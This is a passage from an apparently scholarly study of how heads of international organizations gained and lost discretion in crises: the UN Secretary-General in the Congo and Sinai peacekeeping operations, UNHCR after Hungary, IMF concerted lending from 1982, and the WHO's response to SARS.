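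The Council gave him that authority the same night, by 8 votes to none with 3 abstentions. The UN Security Council's *143 (1960). Resolution of 14 July 1960* (1960) authorized him "to take the necessary steps", in consultation with the Congo's government, to provide military assistance until the country's own forces could do their job. The resolution set no size or end date for the operation and did not mention Katanga. According to the United Nations' *Questions relating to the situation in the Republic of the Congo (Leopoldville)*, a chapter of its yearbook, Hammarskjöld had told the Council before the vote that he would follow his principles of 1958. The Assembly had declined to adopt those principles, but they became the working rules of a much larger operation, with more than 11,000 soldiers in the Congo by the end of July.

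Hammarskjöld filled the gaps in the mandate with his own interpretation, which he sent to the Council on 18 July. Under it, UN troops could go anywhere in the Congo, including Katanga, but they could fight only in self-defense and could not take sides in internal disputes. On the night of 21 to 22 July, the Council's members unanimously commended his action. When the Soviet delegate later criticized him for caution, he replied that the Council had already commended the report in which he set out the limits of his authority.

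The two parts of this reading came into conflict in August. Moïse Tshombe, Katanga's leader, threatened to resist the force, and Hammarskjöld's envoy, Ralph Bunche, reported from the provincial capital that he probably meant it. Hammarskjöld cancelled the troops' entry and went back to the Council, which declared that the force had to enter Katanga but must not influence any internal conflict. In a memorandum to both sides on 10 August, Hammarskjöld concluded from this that the force would not help the central government subdue Katanga, and that UN aircraft would not carry the government's officials there against the province's wishes.

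Lumumba had wanted UN troops partly to end the secession, and he accused Hammarskjöld of misreading the mandate. The Council discussed Lumumba's complaint on 21 August and did not overrule the Secretary-General. Hammarskjöld kept control of how the mandate was interpreted because the members could not agree on another reading. His reading was defensible, since the Council had just repeated the rule against taking sides. But it favored the secessionists while it stood, and no way of running the UN force would have had neutral effects.

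In September Hammarskjöld's staff went further. Kasavubu dismissed Lumumba, and Lumumba declared Kasavubu dismissed in turn. Andrew Cordier, the American official then in charge of the UN mission, closed the airports and the radio station in the capital, saying he wanted to prevent violence. The closures hurt Lumumba more, because he needed to fly in loyal troops, while Kasavubu could broadcast from the neighboring country across the river. No resolution had mentioned airports or radio stations, though Hammarskjöld could defend the closures as part of keeping order. They are the closest the operation came to the secretariat seizing discretion for itself.

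On 17 September the Soviet Union, which supported Lumumba, vetoed a Security Council resolution backing Hammarskjöld. The General Assembly then supported him by 70 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. On 23 September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states. In practice each could have blocked the others, so the proposal would have brought the Council's veto into the secretariat. Hammarskjöld refused to resign and told the Assembly that it was the other members, not the great powers, who needed the UN for their protection.

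Few neutral governments supported the proposal for a three-person leadership, and the Soviet Union eventually dropped it. Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961 on his way to negotiate a cease-fire in Katanga. His successor, U Thant of Burma, agreed to consult a group of senior advisers that included a Soviet and an American official, but he alone held the post. The campaign against the office therefore changed none of its formal powers.

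However, the Security Council did make its instructions more specific. In February 1961, after Lumumba's murder, it allowed the troops to use force as a last resort to prevent civil war. In November it authorized the Secretary-General to use force to remove foreign mercenaries. Both decisions gave the UN more power in the Congo, but they also returned to the member states the central question of what the troops could do, which Hammarskjöld had settled in the summer of 1960 by interpreting the mandate.

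### Money and the withdrawal of 1967

The Congo force cost about 120 million dollars a year, more than the UN's whole regular budget. Under the principles of 1958, every member should have paid a share. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either force and France refused to pay for the Congo, even after the International Court of Justice found in 1962 that the costs were expenses of the organization. By late 1964 the Soviet Union owed so much that, under Article 19 of the Charter, it stood to lose its vote in the Assembly. To avoid a confrontation, the members held almost an entire session without formal votes. In August 1965 the United States stopped trying to enforce the rule and reserved the right to withhold its own payments in future.

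Governments had not amended any rules about the Secretary-General, but he could no longer count on funding for an operation that a great power disliked. The Security Council had already adjusted by March 1964, when it sent a force to Cyprus, funded it through voluntary contributions and limited its first mandate to three months.

The Suez force had no such expiry date. Hammarskjöld had tried to protect it against a sudden change of mind by Egypt by having Egypt and the UN each promise to act in good faith, Egypt when it used its sovereign right to decide about the force. He explained in his study that the two should exchange views before either ended the arrangement early. In a private memorandum of 1957, excerpted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)*, he had gone further and recorded his assumption that Egypt's reasons for consenting would hold until the force had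 completed its task. Egypt had never publicly agreed to anything so binding.

On 18 May 1967 Egypt's foreign minister asked Thant to withdraw the force as soon as possible. Thant met the advisory committee, which could have asked for an Assembly session but did not. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied much of the force, were ready to take their troops home. Thant agreed to Egypt's request within about a day, without consulting Israel, and the soldiers lowered the UN flag in Gaza on 19 May. War broke out on 5 June. In *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)*, Thant (1967) answered his critics at the end of June and complained that their statements were damaging the UN and its peacekeeping.

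Critics thought Thant should have delayed, and the exchange of views Hammarskjöld had promised would have given him a reason to do so. Thant's legal position was strong, because the force had depended on Egypt's consent from the beginning. His decision shows how far discretion and autonomy can diverge, since he could end a ten-year-old military operation without a vote by any member state but had almost no means of continuing it against the host's wishes.

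### The Sinai force of 1973

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli positions in October 1973, governments had a chance to set new terms. By 24 October, the United States and the Soviet Union were each threatening military action. The next day the Security Council created a second emergency force and gave the Secretary-General, Kurt Waldheim, 24 hours to report on it.

Waldheim proposed the terms in the United Nations' *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1973), and the Council approved a revised version on 27 October. The Secretary-General would command the force, but under the Council's authority. He would appoint the field commander with the Council's consent and select the contingents in consultation with it. The Council would decide anything that might affect "the nature or the continued effective functioning of the Force". The mandate would end after six months unless the Council renewed it.

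In the debate of 27 October, the American ambassador, John Scali, said the clause about referral would ensure an orderly withdrawal "but only when the Council so decides", according to the UN Security Council record. A Secretary-General bound by these terms could not have done what Thant did in 1967. India's ambassador, by contrast, said that the Council had entrusted the job to Waldheim and should let him decide how to do it. The Soviet delegate had misgivings about parts of the report but did not oppose it.

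Council members used their say over the contingents at once. Waldheim wanted Canada to run the supply system, because few other countries could do so at short notice. According to the UN Peacekeeping history of the operation, the Soviet Union insisted on including a Warsaw Pact country if a NATO country took part. After a long closed debate, the Council named seven countries for Waldheim to approach, including Canada and Poland, which then took more than two weeks to divide the work between them. Israel refused freedom of movement to troops from Ghana, Indonesia, Poland and Senegal, with which it had no diplomatic relations, although the Council had named the first three. Waldheim protested, but Israel kept the restrictions.

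Even so, the Council's control did not delay the start of the deployment. On the evening of 25 October its president consulted the members informally and told Waldheim he could move Austrian, Finnish and Swedish units from Cyprus. They began to arrive in Egypt the following afternoon. In 1956 the first officers had taken eight days to arrive, although Hammarskjöld had no UN troops nearby to use.

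The Council renewed the mandate eight times. In October 1978 the Soviet Union, which opposed the Camp David agreements between Egypt and Israel, forced the Council to renew it for nine months instead of a year. The mandate lapsed in July 1979, although both Egypt and Israel wanted the force to stay. A permanent member could now end the operation by refusing to renew its mandate, whereas in 1967 the host government was able to end the operation by withdrawing its consent.

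| Decision | Suez force, 1956 | Congo force, 1960 | Sinai force, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the force | General Assembly | Security Council | Security Council |
| Appointing the commander | General Assembly | Secretary-General | Secretary-General, with the Council's consent |
| Choosing the contingents | Secretary-General, from governments' offers | Secretary-General | Secretary-General, in consultation with the Council |
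| Day-to-day direction | Secretary-General | Secretary-General | Secretary-General |
| Ending the force | No date set; Secretary-General agreed to Egypt's request | No date set; troops left in 1964, when the approved money ran out | Security Council, by not renewing the mandate |

The Secretary-General kept or gained ground on some points. The Assembly had appointed the force's commander in 1956, but in 1973 Waldheim chose his own, needing only the Council's agreement. He also wrote the first draft of the force's terms, which included most of Hammarskjöld's principles. The Council had already excluded troops from its permanent members when it created the force. The principle of shared costs, which the financing crisis had broken, also returned. The soldiers gained a wider right to use force. Hammarskjöld had allowed them to resist an armed attack or an attempt to drive them from their positions,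 while Waldheim also allowed them to resist any forceful attempt to stop them from carrying out their mandate.

### How much executive power lasted

The legal scholar Anne Orford traces a lasting form of international executive rule to Hammarskjöld's years. In *International Authority and the Responsibility to Protect* (2011), she argues that UN officials developed practices of policing, administration and protection in newly independent countries, and that a general theory to justify them came only decades later. Guy Fiti Sinclair, in *To Reform the World* (2017), argues that international organizations have expanded their powers by reinterpreting their charters in practice, without formal amendment. Peacekeeping is one of his main examples.

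The documents support much of this. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping, and in 1956 Hammarskjöld had to invent it within days. By 1973 governments on both sides of the Cold War treated it as a normal instrument, with principles that a Secretary-General could draft overnight. Commanding soldiers had become part of his job, and it remained so despite Soviet hostility and the failure of 1967.

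Orford and Sinclair, however, write mostly about what the UN as a whole can do, and their evidence is weaker on the division of power inside it. Between 1960 and 1973 the organization's authority to intervene grew, while the Secretary-General lost part of his control over when a force should leave, who should serve in it and how to interpret an ambiguous mandate. The term "executive expansion" fits if it means that the secretariat acquired a permanent operational role, but not if it means that Secretaries-General kept the political freedom Hammarskjöld had in the summer of 1960.

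The powers the Secretary-General gained during the Suez crisis were intact after one year. After five years the Soviet Union was attacking them, and after ten they still existed formally but lacked secure funding. The Security Council first attached formal limits in 1973, 17 years after the crisis, when it approved terms for a new force. Day-to-day command is best classed as a practice that lasted through repeated use. The Council used similar terms for Lebanon in 1978, but governments never wrote a general power of command into the Charter. The Secretary-General's freedom to end a force himself was rolled back.

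The Congo gives a more one-sided result. Article 99 survived unchanged, but the Charter had granted that power long before the crisis, and later Secretaries-General rarely invoked it explicitly. In 1960 Hammarskjöld added the freedom to settle disputed political questions by interpreting a vague mandate. The Council began to take this freedom back in 1961 and restricted it further with the referral clause of 1973, so it also counts as rollback. The attack on the post itself failed, which suggests that governments could object to how a Secretary-General used his powers without wanting a weaker office.

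Disappointment with the Congo and with Thant's withdrawal explains part of this. Scali's remark about withdrawal makes little sense without the events of 1967, and it fits the proportionality theory, which predicts new limits after a failure. The quarrel over Canada and Poland had more to do with the balance between the two alliances. The Council could also supervise the Sinai force because the superpowers were willing to agree on a force. In 1956 vetoes had paralyzed the Council, and an Assembly of 76 members could not run a military operation. Hammarskjöld probably had some of his discretion only because no smaller group of governments could exercise it.

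### The refugee agency after Hungary

The Hungarian uprising coincided with the Suez crisis. Soviet troops crushed it in November 1956, and about 200,000 people fled, most of them to Austria. The UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) was then a small office with little money, and the General Assembly had to renew its mandate every few years. The 1951 Refugee Convention covered people who had become refugees because of events before 1 January 1951, so it seemed to exclude the Hungarians.

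Paul Weis, UNHCR's legal adviser, argued that the 1951 cut-off date applied only to the cause of a refugee's flight, and that the flight could come later. In his view, the people leaving Hungary in 1956 were fleeing the effects of the Communist takeover of the late 1940s. UNHCR's statute also contained a second definition of a refugee with no cut-off date. The office could therefore treat the Hungarians as refugees, and it did so as a group, without first examining every case. It did not act solely on its own initiative, since Austria had asked for help and the Assembly had called on the office to assist as early as 9 November.

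The Assembly then widened the office's reach by resolution. In 1957 it authorized the High Commissioner to use his "good offices", a diplomatic term for informal help, to encourage contributions for Chinese refugees in Hong Kong, whose legal position was awkward because two governments claimed to represent China. In 1959 it allowed him to pass on contributions for other refugees outside the UN's competence, without naming a particular group. By 1961 it mentioned refugees for whom he extended his good offices alongside those within his mandate, and it no longer limited those good offices to fundraising. A 1967 protocol removed the cutoff date from the refugee definition for the states that joined it.

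Gil Loescher, in *The UNHCR and World Politics* (2001), regards Hungary as a turning point that made the office the UN's leading body in refugee emergencies. He gives much of the credit to the High Commissioner, Auguste Lindt, but stresses how much the office depended on governments. Barnett and Finnemore put more weight on the staff's legal and moral authority, which let the staff widen the category of people they could help. Weis's argument is good evidence for their view, because a less inventive lawyer could easily have told the office to stay out. But it succeeded at a time when Western governments wanted to help people fleeing Soviet tanks and the United States, which had previously preferred refugee bodies under its own influence, had a use for a UN agency.

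By the common test, the result is codification with limits. The members turned an improvised interpretation into a series of resolutions and then into treaty law. They also created an executive committee of governments, which began to supervise the office's programs in 1959, and they kept renewing the office's mandate for limited periods until 2003. UNHCR's gains were easier to accept than Hammarskjöld's because it paid for most of its relief work from voluntary contributions. A government that disliked an operation could decline to support it, whereas the Soviet Union had been billed for the Congo operation.

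## The IMF in the debt crisis of 1982 and the crises of the 1990s

The IMF lends foreign currency to countries that cannot meet their payments abroad, and the borrower promises in return to change its economic policies. In 1982 the IMF's Managing Director, Jacques de Larosière, used a loan to Mexico to make hundreds of private banks lend more, a task no treaty or resolution had given him. In the crises of the 1990s, finance officials from the largest member states often decided how much the IMF would lend.

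### Who decides on a loan

A team of staff economists negotiates the terms of a loan with the borrowing government, and the Managing Director decides what the team may offer. In November 1985, for example, de Larosière wrote on the briefing paper for a mission to Bolivia that the country needed "more than the classical remedies", and he asked the staff to consider very generous debt relief. Once the two sides agree, the government sets out its promises in a Letter of Intent. The Managing Director then takes the loan to the Executive Board, which he chairs. The IMF pays the money in installments and suspends them if the country misses its targets, unless the Board grants a waiver.

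The Board has weak control over the content of a loan. Stone's *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, a study for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, explains that the Board does not formally amend the conditions in individual programs. Management anticipates objections and secures a comfortable majority before the meeting, which in practice means getting the support of the G-7, the group of seven large industrial democracies led by the United States.

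Management gains influence when a country may be days from default, because directors need time to read papers and consult their capitals. The need for secrecy has a similar effect, since news of an approaching crisis can set off capital flight. Stone found that IMF officials did not trust the Board with confidential information, and that staff had to support management's view in front of the Board. By the time directors vote, rejecting a loan may itself cause a panic.

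Management can also decide when a loan is ready for a vote. A Managing Director can hold a loan back without any votes, while directors who want to force a vote have to organize against their own chairman. De Larosière used this advantage in 1982.

### De Larosière's condition for Mexico

Mexico's public-sector foreign debt grew from $4 billion in 1973 to $43 billion in 1981. On 12 August 1982 the finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, telephoned IMF managing director Jacques de Larosière, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker and the US Treasury Secretary to say that Mexico could not repay the bank loans due four days later. The United States advanced $1 billion for oil and guaranteed about $1 billion of credit for food. American and other central banks then put together $1.85 billion to last until IMF money arrived, and the commercial banks agreed to wait 90 days for repayment.

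The IMF normally estimated how much a country could borrow from banks and built its program on that figure. By late October de Larosière had concluded that this would not work for Mexico, because the banks might use the IMF's loans to get their own money out. *The Mexican Crisis*, a chapter of James Boughton's official history of the IMF, gives de Larosière's calculation for 1983. Mexico needed about $8.25 billion to cover its external deficit, repay emergency loans and rebuild its reserves. The IMF could lend $1.3 billion that year and governments about $2 billion, which left roughly $5 billion for the banks.

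In the first week of November, de Larosière discussed the problem with Volcker, Anthony Solomon of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Gordon Richardson, governor of the Bank of England. On 16 November he met representatives of 17 large banks in New York. He told them he would not take the loan to the Board until the banks had promised the $5 billion, and he wanted the promises in writing by 15 December. This approach became known as concerted lending.

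The banks had a collective interest in agreeing to lend. Mexico's public sector owed them about $10 billion in interest for 1983, so if they lent $5 billion they would still receive $5 billion more than they paid out. But a small bank could do better by refusing to lend and collecting its interest from the money other banks put in. If enough banks did this, the rescue would fail and all the banks would lose. The small banks mattered because the 25 largest creditors were to supply only a little over $2 billion of the $5 billion, and the last $1 billion had to come from more than 400 others.

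De Larosière first asked each bank to increase its loans to Mexico by 9 percent and then settled for 7. He also accepted that the last signatures would come late, and proposed going to the Board once the banks had pledged a "critical mass" of 95 percent. The banks suggested about 70 percent, and the two sides agreed on 90. On 23 December the signed pledges came to $4.32 billion, or 86 percent. De Larosière went ahead anyway, and the Board unanimously approved a three-year loan of $3.75 billion. The last of 526 banks signed in March 1983.

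Boughton's official history mentions no Board decision authorizing this condition in advance. Directors must have known about it, because de Larosière had hinted at it in a speech on 9 November and later kept the main creditor governments informed. At the meeting on 23 December they generally supported what he had done but said it should remain an exception. Kenen (2003), in *Refocusing the Fund*, notes that the history is officially sponsored but considers it more than a chronicle. An official historian might well make a Managing Director look more decisive than he was, but Boughton worked from Board minutes and internal files and reports the directors' reservations.

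De Larosière therefore seized this discretion, though there were milder precedents. According to the IMF's *Crisis and Strategy*, another chapter of the history, the IMF had obtained informal promises from Jamaica's banks in 1978, and in 1979 it had made further lending to Sudan depend on the country clearing about $1 billion in overdue payments to banks. But nobody had previously demanded written commitments for a fixed sum from hundreds of banks. Even before the crisis, some directors had complained that the IMF was becoming too close to the banks.

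De Larosière's independence from the United States is easier to judge than Hammarskjöld's at Suez, because he and the US Treasury openly disagreed. In early September the deputy Treasury secretary, Tim McNamar, demanded that the IMF lend to Mexico immediately. De Larosière held out until Mexico had an economic program and complete financing. But he relied on American help in pressing the banks. On the evening of the New York meeting, Volcker assured bankers that supervisors would not criticize new loans made in support of an IMF program. De Larosière could hardly have carried out his plan if the Federal Reserve had opposed it.

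### From exception to routine

On 6 April 1983 the Board endorsed concerted lending for exceptional cases in which a large debtor's difficulties threatened the financial system, but it declined to set precise criteria. The Dutch director, Jacques Polak, warned that the IMF had gone "almost to the limit of what is proper".

The limit was first tested two weeks later. According to the IMF's *Containing the Crisis, 1983–85*, de Larosière had already obtained assurances from Uruguay's banks that they would lend another $240 million. Polak and several other directors objected that Uruguay was a well-run country that could reach a voluntary agreement with its banks. De Larosière replied that the program would fail without the money, and that a small country should not have to wait while larger ones received stronger help. The Board sided with him. It kept the restriction to exceptional cases but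 did not try again to define them.

Concerted lending became almost routine in Latin America. Boughton's list of debt crises shows it in eleven episodes between 1982 and 1986, in seven countries, one of which, Côte d'Ivoire, was in Africa.

The method also gave the banks a near veto over IMF loans. In 1984 the banks refused to sign an agreement with Chile unless its government continued to subsidize payments on private companies' debts. The IMF's staff disliked the subsidy, which increased the budget deficit. But the IMF would not lend without a bank agreement, a condition de Larosière had set to put pressure on the banks, so the staff gave way and the Board approved the arrangement.

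Small countries fared worse because the banks had less to lose if those countries defaulted. IMF staff later estimated that Brazil, Mexico and Argentina received $15 billion in net lending from commercial banks between 1983 and 1986. Over the same period, banks withdrew $4 billion more from twelve smaller debtors than they lent to them.

### The new policy of 1989

The banks gradually became harder to pressure into new lending. In May 1987 Citibank set aside $3 billion against losses in developing countries, and other banks also strengthened their reserves. Because they had already prepared for losses, the banks had less reason to lend more money to avoid them.

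The IMF began to make exceptions in June 1986, when the Board approved a loan to Bolivia, which had fallen far behind on its payments to banks. No director questioned the decision. In 1987 Costa Rica's finance minister asked the IMF to lend without waiting for the banks. Michel Camdessus, who had succeeded de Larosière that January, was willing only if the banks' negotiating committee agreed. The committee gave a general statement of support, and the Board reluctantly approved the loan in October.

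In February 1988 Camdessus suggested that the IMF go further and help countries exchange their bank loans for bonds of lower value, perhaps by guaranteeing the bonds. The IMF's *Debt Denouement, 1987–89* records that he failed to interest senior American officials, and that a related staff proposal failed to win consensus on the Board in March. A small staff group then studied debt relief so secretly that few of their colleagues knew the group existed.

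The policy changed after Nicholas Brady became US Treasury Secretary in September 1988. His deputy, David Mulford, worked out a debt relief plan with other American officials, then discussed it with Camdessus and the other G-7 governments. According to the next volume of the IMF history, Mulford's Japanese counterpart, Makoto Utsumi, was also involved. Brady announced the plan on 10 March 1989, and within a month the G-7 and the committee of ministers that guides the IMF had endorsed it. In May, the Board argued for three working days over how much IMF money to commit and under what conditions. Germany and Britain wanted tighter limits, while the United States, most developing countries and Camdessus wanted to change the plan as little as possible.

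The staff still had some influence. They persuaded the US Treasury to propose that banks waive contract clauses that allowed a single small creditor to block a deal. They also advised indebted governments on how to assess the banks' offers, often secretly and against the wishes of American officials. But management could not change the policy in 1988 without American support, and when the policy did change in 1989, the US government set the timetable.

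Under the new policy, the IMF could lend to a country that was behind on payments to its banks if prompt support was essential to the program, negotiations with the banks were under way, and an agreement was likely within a reasonable time. Management was to consult directors early in such cases. The Board kept the "critical mass" method as an option and continued to refuse loans to countries in arrears to other governments.

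The discretion de Larosière seized in 1982 had been codified, with limits, within a year. From May 1989, management could still insist on bank commitments but could also recommend a loan without them. The Board never punished anyone for the practice or ruled it improper. It became less useful because the banks feared default less. An emergency power over outsiders may depend on how vulnerable they are, which is easy to miss in theories that focus on votes or public argument.

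### Larger loans and the G-7

Stone's study covers Mexico in 1995, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997, Russia and Brazil in 1998, and Argentina in 2001. He interviewed current and former IMF officials and used highly classified files. Because the study drew on those files, the IMF published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check his account of individual decisions.

He found that informal bargaining replaced the normal lending limit of 300 percent of a country's quota, its subscription to the IMF. The G-7 deputies, the senior finance ministry officials responsible for international affairs, usually set the amount in a conference call. The United States played a central role every time. Mexico's loan in 1995 was 688 percent of its quota, and South Korea's in 1997 was 1,939 percent.

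The Mexican loan also shows how a Managing Director could act against some large shareholders with the support of another. At the end of January 1995, after the US Congress had balked at a rescue plan, Camdessus agreed overnight to seek $17.8 billion from the Board instead of the planned $7.8 billion. The Board approved the loan on 1 February, but several European directors abstained, complaining that they had received almost no notice. Camdessus had gone beyond what the Board had discussed, but to help the United States, the IMF's most powerful member.

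In Asia, large shareholders also influenced the conditions of loans. Stone reports that informal intervention by G-7 officials peaked there, and that the United States was dominant in setting structural conditions for Indonesia and South Korea. These conditions went beyond budgets and interest rates to how the economy worked, such as the rules for banks and foreign investors. In December 1997, G-7 finance ministries and central banks led the effort to persuade commercial banks to renew their loans to South Korea, whereas in 1982 de Larosière had made the equivalent demand himself.

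In Russia the main problem was enforcement. Under IMF rules, lending would have stopped when the government missed its targets, but large shareholders pressed management to recommend waivers. Stone argues that weak enforcement prepared the way for Russia's crisis in 1998 and Argentina's in 2001. His statistical work supports part of this argument. Among 26 post-communist countries, those that received a lot of American aid had their IMF programs suspended for much shorter periods. Aid from other rich countries made no difference, so it is less likely that the IMF was just lenient towards countries that every donor considered important. He found a similar pattern in 53 African countries, where close ties to France and membership of the Commonwealth were also associated with shorter suspensions.

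Stone's evidence on the amounts and the conditions is harder to interpret. He notes that American preferences usually did not differ much from those of other G-7 governments or from the IMF's preferred strategy. He adds that the substance of the conditions tended to be left to the IMF, though this varied between cases. When the Treasury and the staff want the same thing, a telephone call from the Treasury does not prove that the Treasury overruled the staff. Waivers are better evidence, because the IMF had to depart from its default rule to grant them.

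### Where the staff kept their influence

Lisa Martin is one of three political scientists who give the IMF staff a larger role. She traced the development of loan conditions in a 2006 chapter, published in the same volume as the essay by Hawkins and colleagues on delegation. She distinguishes the powers that states formally delegate from the influence that staff have in practice. In her account, the staff gain influence when they know more about a borrower than the directors do, and when member states disagree. The staff know more about the borrower in most loans, since only they took part in the negotiations.

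Mark Copelovitch tested the effect of disagreement among the IMF's main shareholders in *Master or Servant?* (2010), a statistical study of 197 IMF loans to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003. He treats the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France as a collective principal and argues that differences among them help explain the size and conditions of loans. Sometimes the five trade favors or block one another, and sometimes their differences leave the staff free to use its own judgment. Whether the staff or the United States runs the IMF therefore varies from borrower to borrower, depending on how far the main shareholders agree.

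In *Capital Ideas* (2010), based on IMF archives and interviews, Jeffrey Chwieroth argues that the IMF's staff came to favor the free movement of capital through recruitment, professional training and internal debate. They began to encourage governments to remove capital controls even though the IMF's treaty gave it no general authority to require this. In 1997 members considered an amendment that would have granted that authority, but the Asian crisis stalled the proposal. Chwieroth later found that officials who shared the staff's views obtained larger loans, which suggests that the staff also influence individual decisions.

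These studies are compatible with most of Stone's findings. Copelovitch's sample includes many loans that never threatened the world's financial system, and Chwieroth's book is about ideas that developed over decades. Stone chose six crises in which large shareholders had the most reason to intervene. The staff could write most of a program in 1997 and still have little say over its size or over what happened when the borrower broke its promises.

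### Wider reach, less independence

| Episode | Source of the discretion | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding bank commitments, 1982 | Seized by the Managing Director | Codified with limits in 1983; optional after 1989 |
| Lending despite arrears to banks, 1986 to 1988 | Granted by the Board case by case | Codified with limits in 1989 |
| Very large loans, 1995 to 2001 | Granted under an existing exception, with amounts settled by the G-7 | Codified with limits in 2002 |
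| Waivers for politically important borrowers, 1990s | Granted by the Board under informal pressure | Continued as a practice |

The IMF's reach clearly grew. The IMF (2002) dates its modern role as a financial crisis manager to 1982. Its loans grew to several times the normal limit, and its conditions extended to parts of the economy it had left alone. In 2002 it adopted a framework for very large loans to try to reconcile the formal limits with its actual practice.

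Management's independence in the largest crises probably shrank between 1982 and the 1990s. De Larosière resisted the US Treasury in 1982 and chose his own method. Camdessus had to wait for the Treasury in 1988, and in the 1990s he needed the G-7 deputies to agree before he could offer a large loan. Part of the contrast may come from the sources, since Boughton wrote from inside the IMF and Stone was looking for evidence of outside influence. A simpler explanation is that the loans grew. The IMF approved $3.75 billion for Mexico in 1982 and $17.8 billion in 1995, and governments had more reason to supervise a Managing Director who was committing that much of their money.

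## The WHO from SARS to swine flu and Ebola, 2003 to 2016

A UN Secretary-General needs troops to act in a crisis and an IMF Managing Director needs money, but much of what a WHO Director-General does in an epidemic is publish information. Governments cannot easily undo a warning once newspapers have printed it. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, member states gave the Director-General permanent emergency powers, which were used in 2009 against an influenza that turned out to be mild and in 2014 against an Ebola epidemic that had already been spreading for months.

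### The old regulations and the plans to replace them

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding rules on how states report and respond to diseases that cross borders. By the time of SARS, the 1969 version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had to report cases of these diseases, but many did not, because they feared damage to their prestige or trade. The secretariat could publish only information that governments had approved. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, describe the result as a national veto in practice, since a government could prevent the WHO from acting by not reporting cases.

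The secretariat had more freedom outside the regulations. The WHO's constitution makes it responsible for providing information and advice on health, and Cortell and Peterson point out that no coalition of states, however large, can alter the reports of its expert committees. Neither the regulations nor the constitution fully covered new diseases. Governments did not have to report them, and the secretariat could advise doctors about them but had no clear authority to announce an outbreak that a government denied.

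In 1995 the secretariat began lobbying members for new regulations. It wanted permission to use information from sources other than governments, and rules that covered any serious outbreak instead of a fixed list of diseases. The WHO's standing was low at the time, partly because critics thought it had done too little about HIV/AIDS.

WHO staff began using unofficial information about outbreaks before they had formal permission. A nongovernmental group had started ProMED, an internet service for reporting outbreaks, in 1994. In 1997 the WHO began using a network that searched news and other unofficial sources, and by 1998 it had its own alert network. The World Health Assembly did not formally approve the use of unofficial sources until 2001. Until then, according to Cortell and Peterson, the staff were working outside their mandate while lobbying to change it.

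Extending the rules to new diseases took longer. The drafters could not find a reliable way to define in advance which outbreaks would count as emergencies, and they gave only a vague description of the measures the WHO might recommend. But by 2002 the secretariat was proposing that the regulations cover all "public health emergencies of international concern", the term members later adopted.

### SARS, 2003

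SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities at first withheld information about it, and the WHO learned of it from unofficial sources in February 2003. On 12 March the secretariat, led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, issued a global alert. WHO officials then repeatedly accused China in public of denying their staff access to Guangdong, the province where the epidemic seemed to have started. The WHO did not normally criticize its members openly, and China had no obligation to report SARS because the regulations did not cover it.

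In early April the secretariat advised travelers to postpone all but essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. Over the following weeks it extended the warning until it covered ten areas in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Canada. It did not involve their governments in the decision. Some WHO staff objected because they thought the organization would lose credibility if it had misjudged the danger.

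The affected governments protested, but they worked to meet the medical criteria the WHO had set for lifting the warnings. Kreuder-Sonnen quotes a Washington Post report that compared the WHO to the unelected leader of a lifeboat, who "gave orders that no one wanted to be the first to disobey". SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774. The disease stopped spreading between people within months, and most governments gave the WHO much of the credit.

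The warnings cost China and Canada trade and tourism, but they cost other powerful members nothing and helped protect them from the disease. The secretariat could act against two influential governments while the rest approved, but the SARS outbreak did not show whether it could have acted against the wishes of most large members.

### Inside or outside the mandate

Cortell and Peterson regard the WHO's response to SARS as slippage, a form of agency slack. They rely on David Fidler, an American scholar of international health law, who found that the travel warnings exceeded even the powers the WHO was requesting at the time. The secretariat's reform proposals referred to recommendations to member states, but in 2003 it warned travelers directly.

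Adam Kamradt-Scott, who studies the politics of global health, argued in a 2007 conference paper that the purposes set out in the WHO's constitution might justify the whole response. The constitution makes the WHO the directing and coordinating authority on international health work and gives it the task of advancing the fight against epidemics. His later book, *Managing Global Health Security* (2015), again describes the secretariat as trying to fulfil responsibilities that states had delegated to it.

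Lawyers call a power implied if an organization needs it to do its job but no article of its constitution mentions it. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022), in *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers*, find an implied basis for the SARS measures in the same parts of the constitution. However, they note that the constitution says the WHO gives aid in emergencies "upon the request or acceptance of Governments", and that it is doubtful that governments accepted such a large extension of the WHO's role. One could reply that a warning to travelers is advice to the rest of the world, not aid to the country concerned.

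Whether the WHO secretariat exceeded its authority during SARS depends on the measure. The World Health Assembly had approved the use of unofficial reports in 2001, so the secretariat was using discretion it had been granted when it relied on them. Its public criticism of China mainly broke with diplomatic custom. For the travel warnings, the WHO's defenders can cite only the organization's general purposes, and if those were enough, almost any public health measure would be lawful. The warnings are best classed as seized discretion, though some lawyers disagree.

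### From the practice of 2003 to the regulations of 2005

The members began to attach conditions before the outbreak was over. In a resolution of May 2003, the Assembly asked the Director-General to issue alerts about future threats, but said he should first inform the government concerned. Negotiations on the regulations then moved quickly. In January 2005 the chair circulated a new draft, prepared in close cooperation with the secretariat. In an introductory note to WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), the chair wrote of "overwhelming support" for the general approach. The Assembly adopted the new regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in 2007.

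Articles 9 to 11 of the WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) let the secretariat use reports from any source, but it must ask the state concerned to verify an unofficial report before acting on it. The state has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it then turns down the WHO's offer to help assess the danger, the WHO may share its information with other states when the risk is large enough. Governments that report their own outbreaks have more protection, because the WHO generally has to keep their information from other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders or found that local control is likely to fail.

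Under Article 12, the Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Article 1 defines this as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. Heath (2016), in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, observes that this definition contains no concrete rule about when to declare a PHEIC. The Director-General must consult the affected state and consider the scientific evidence and the advice of an Emergency Committee, but is not bound by any of them and can declare a PHEIC even if the state objects.

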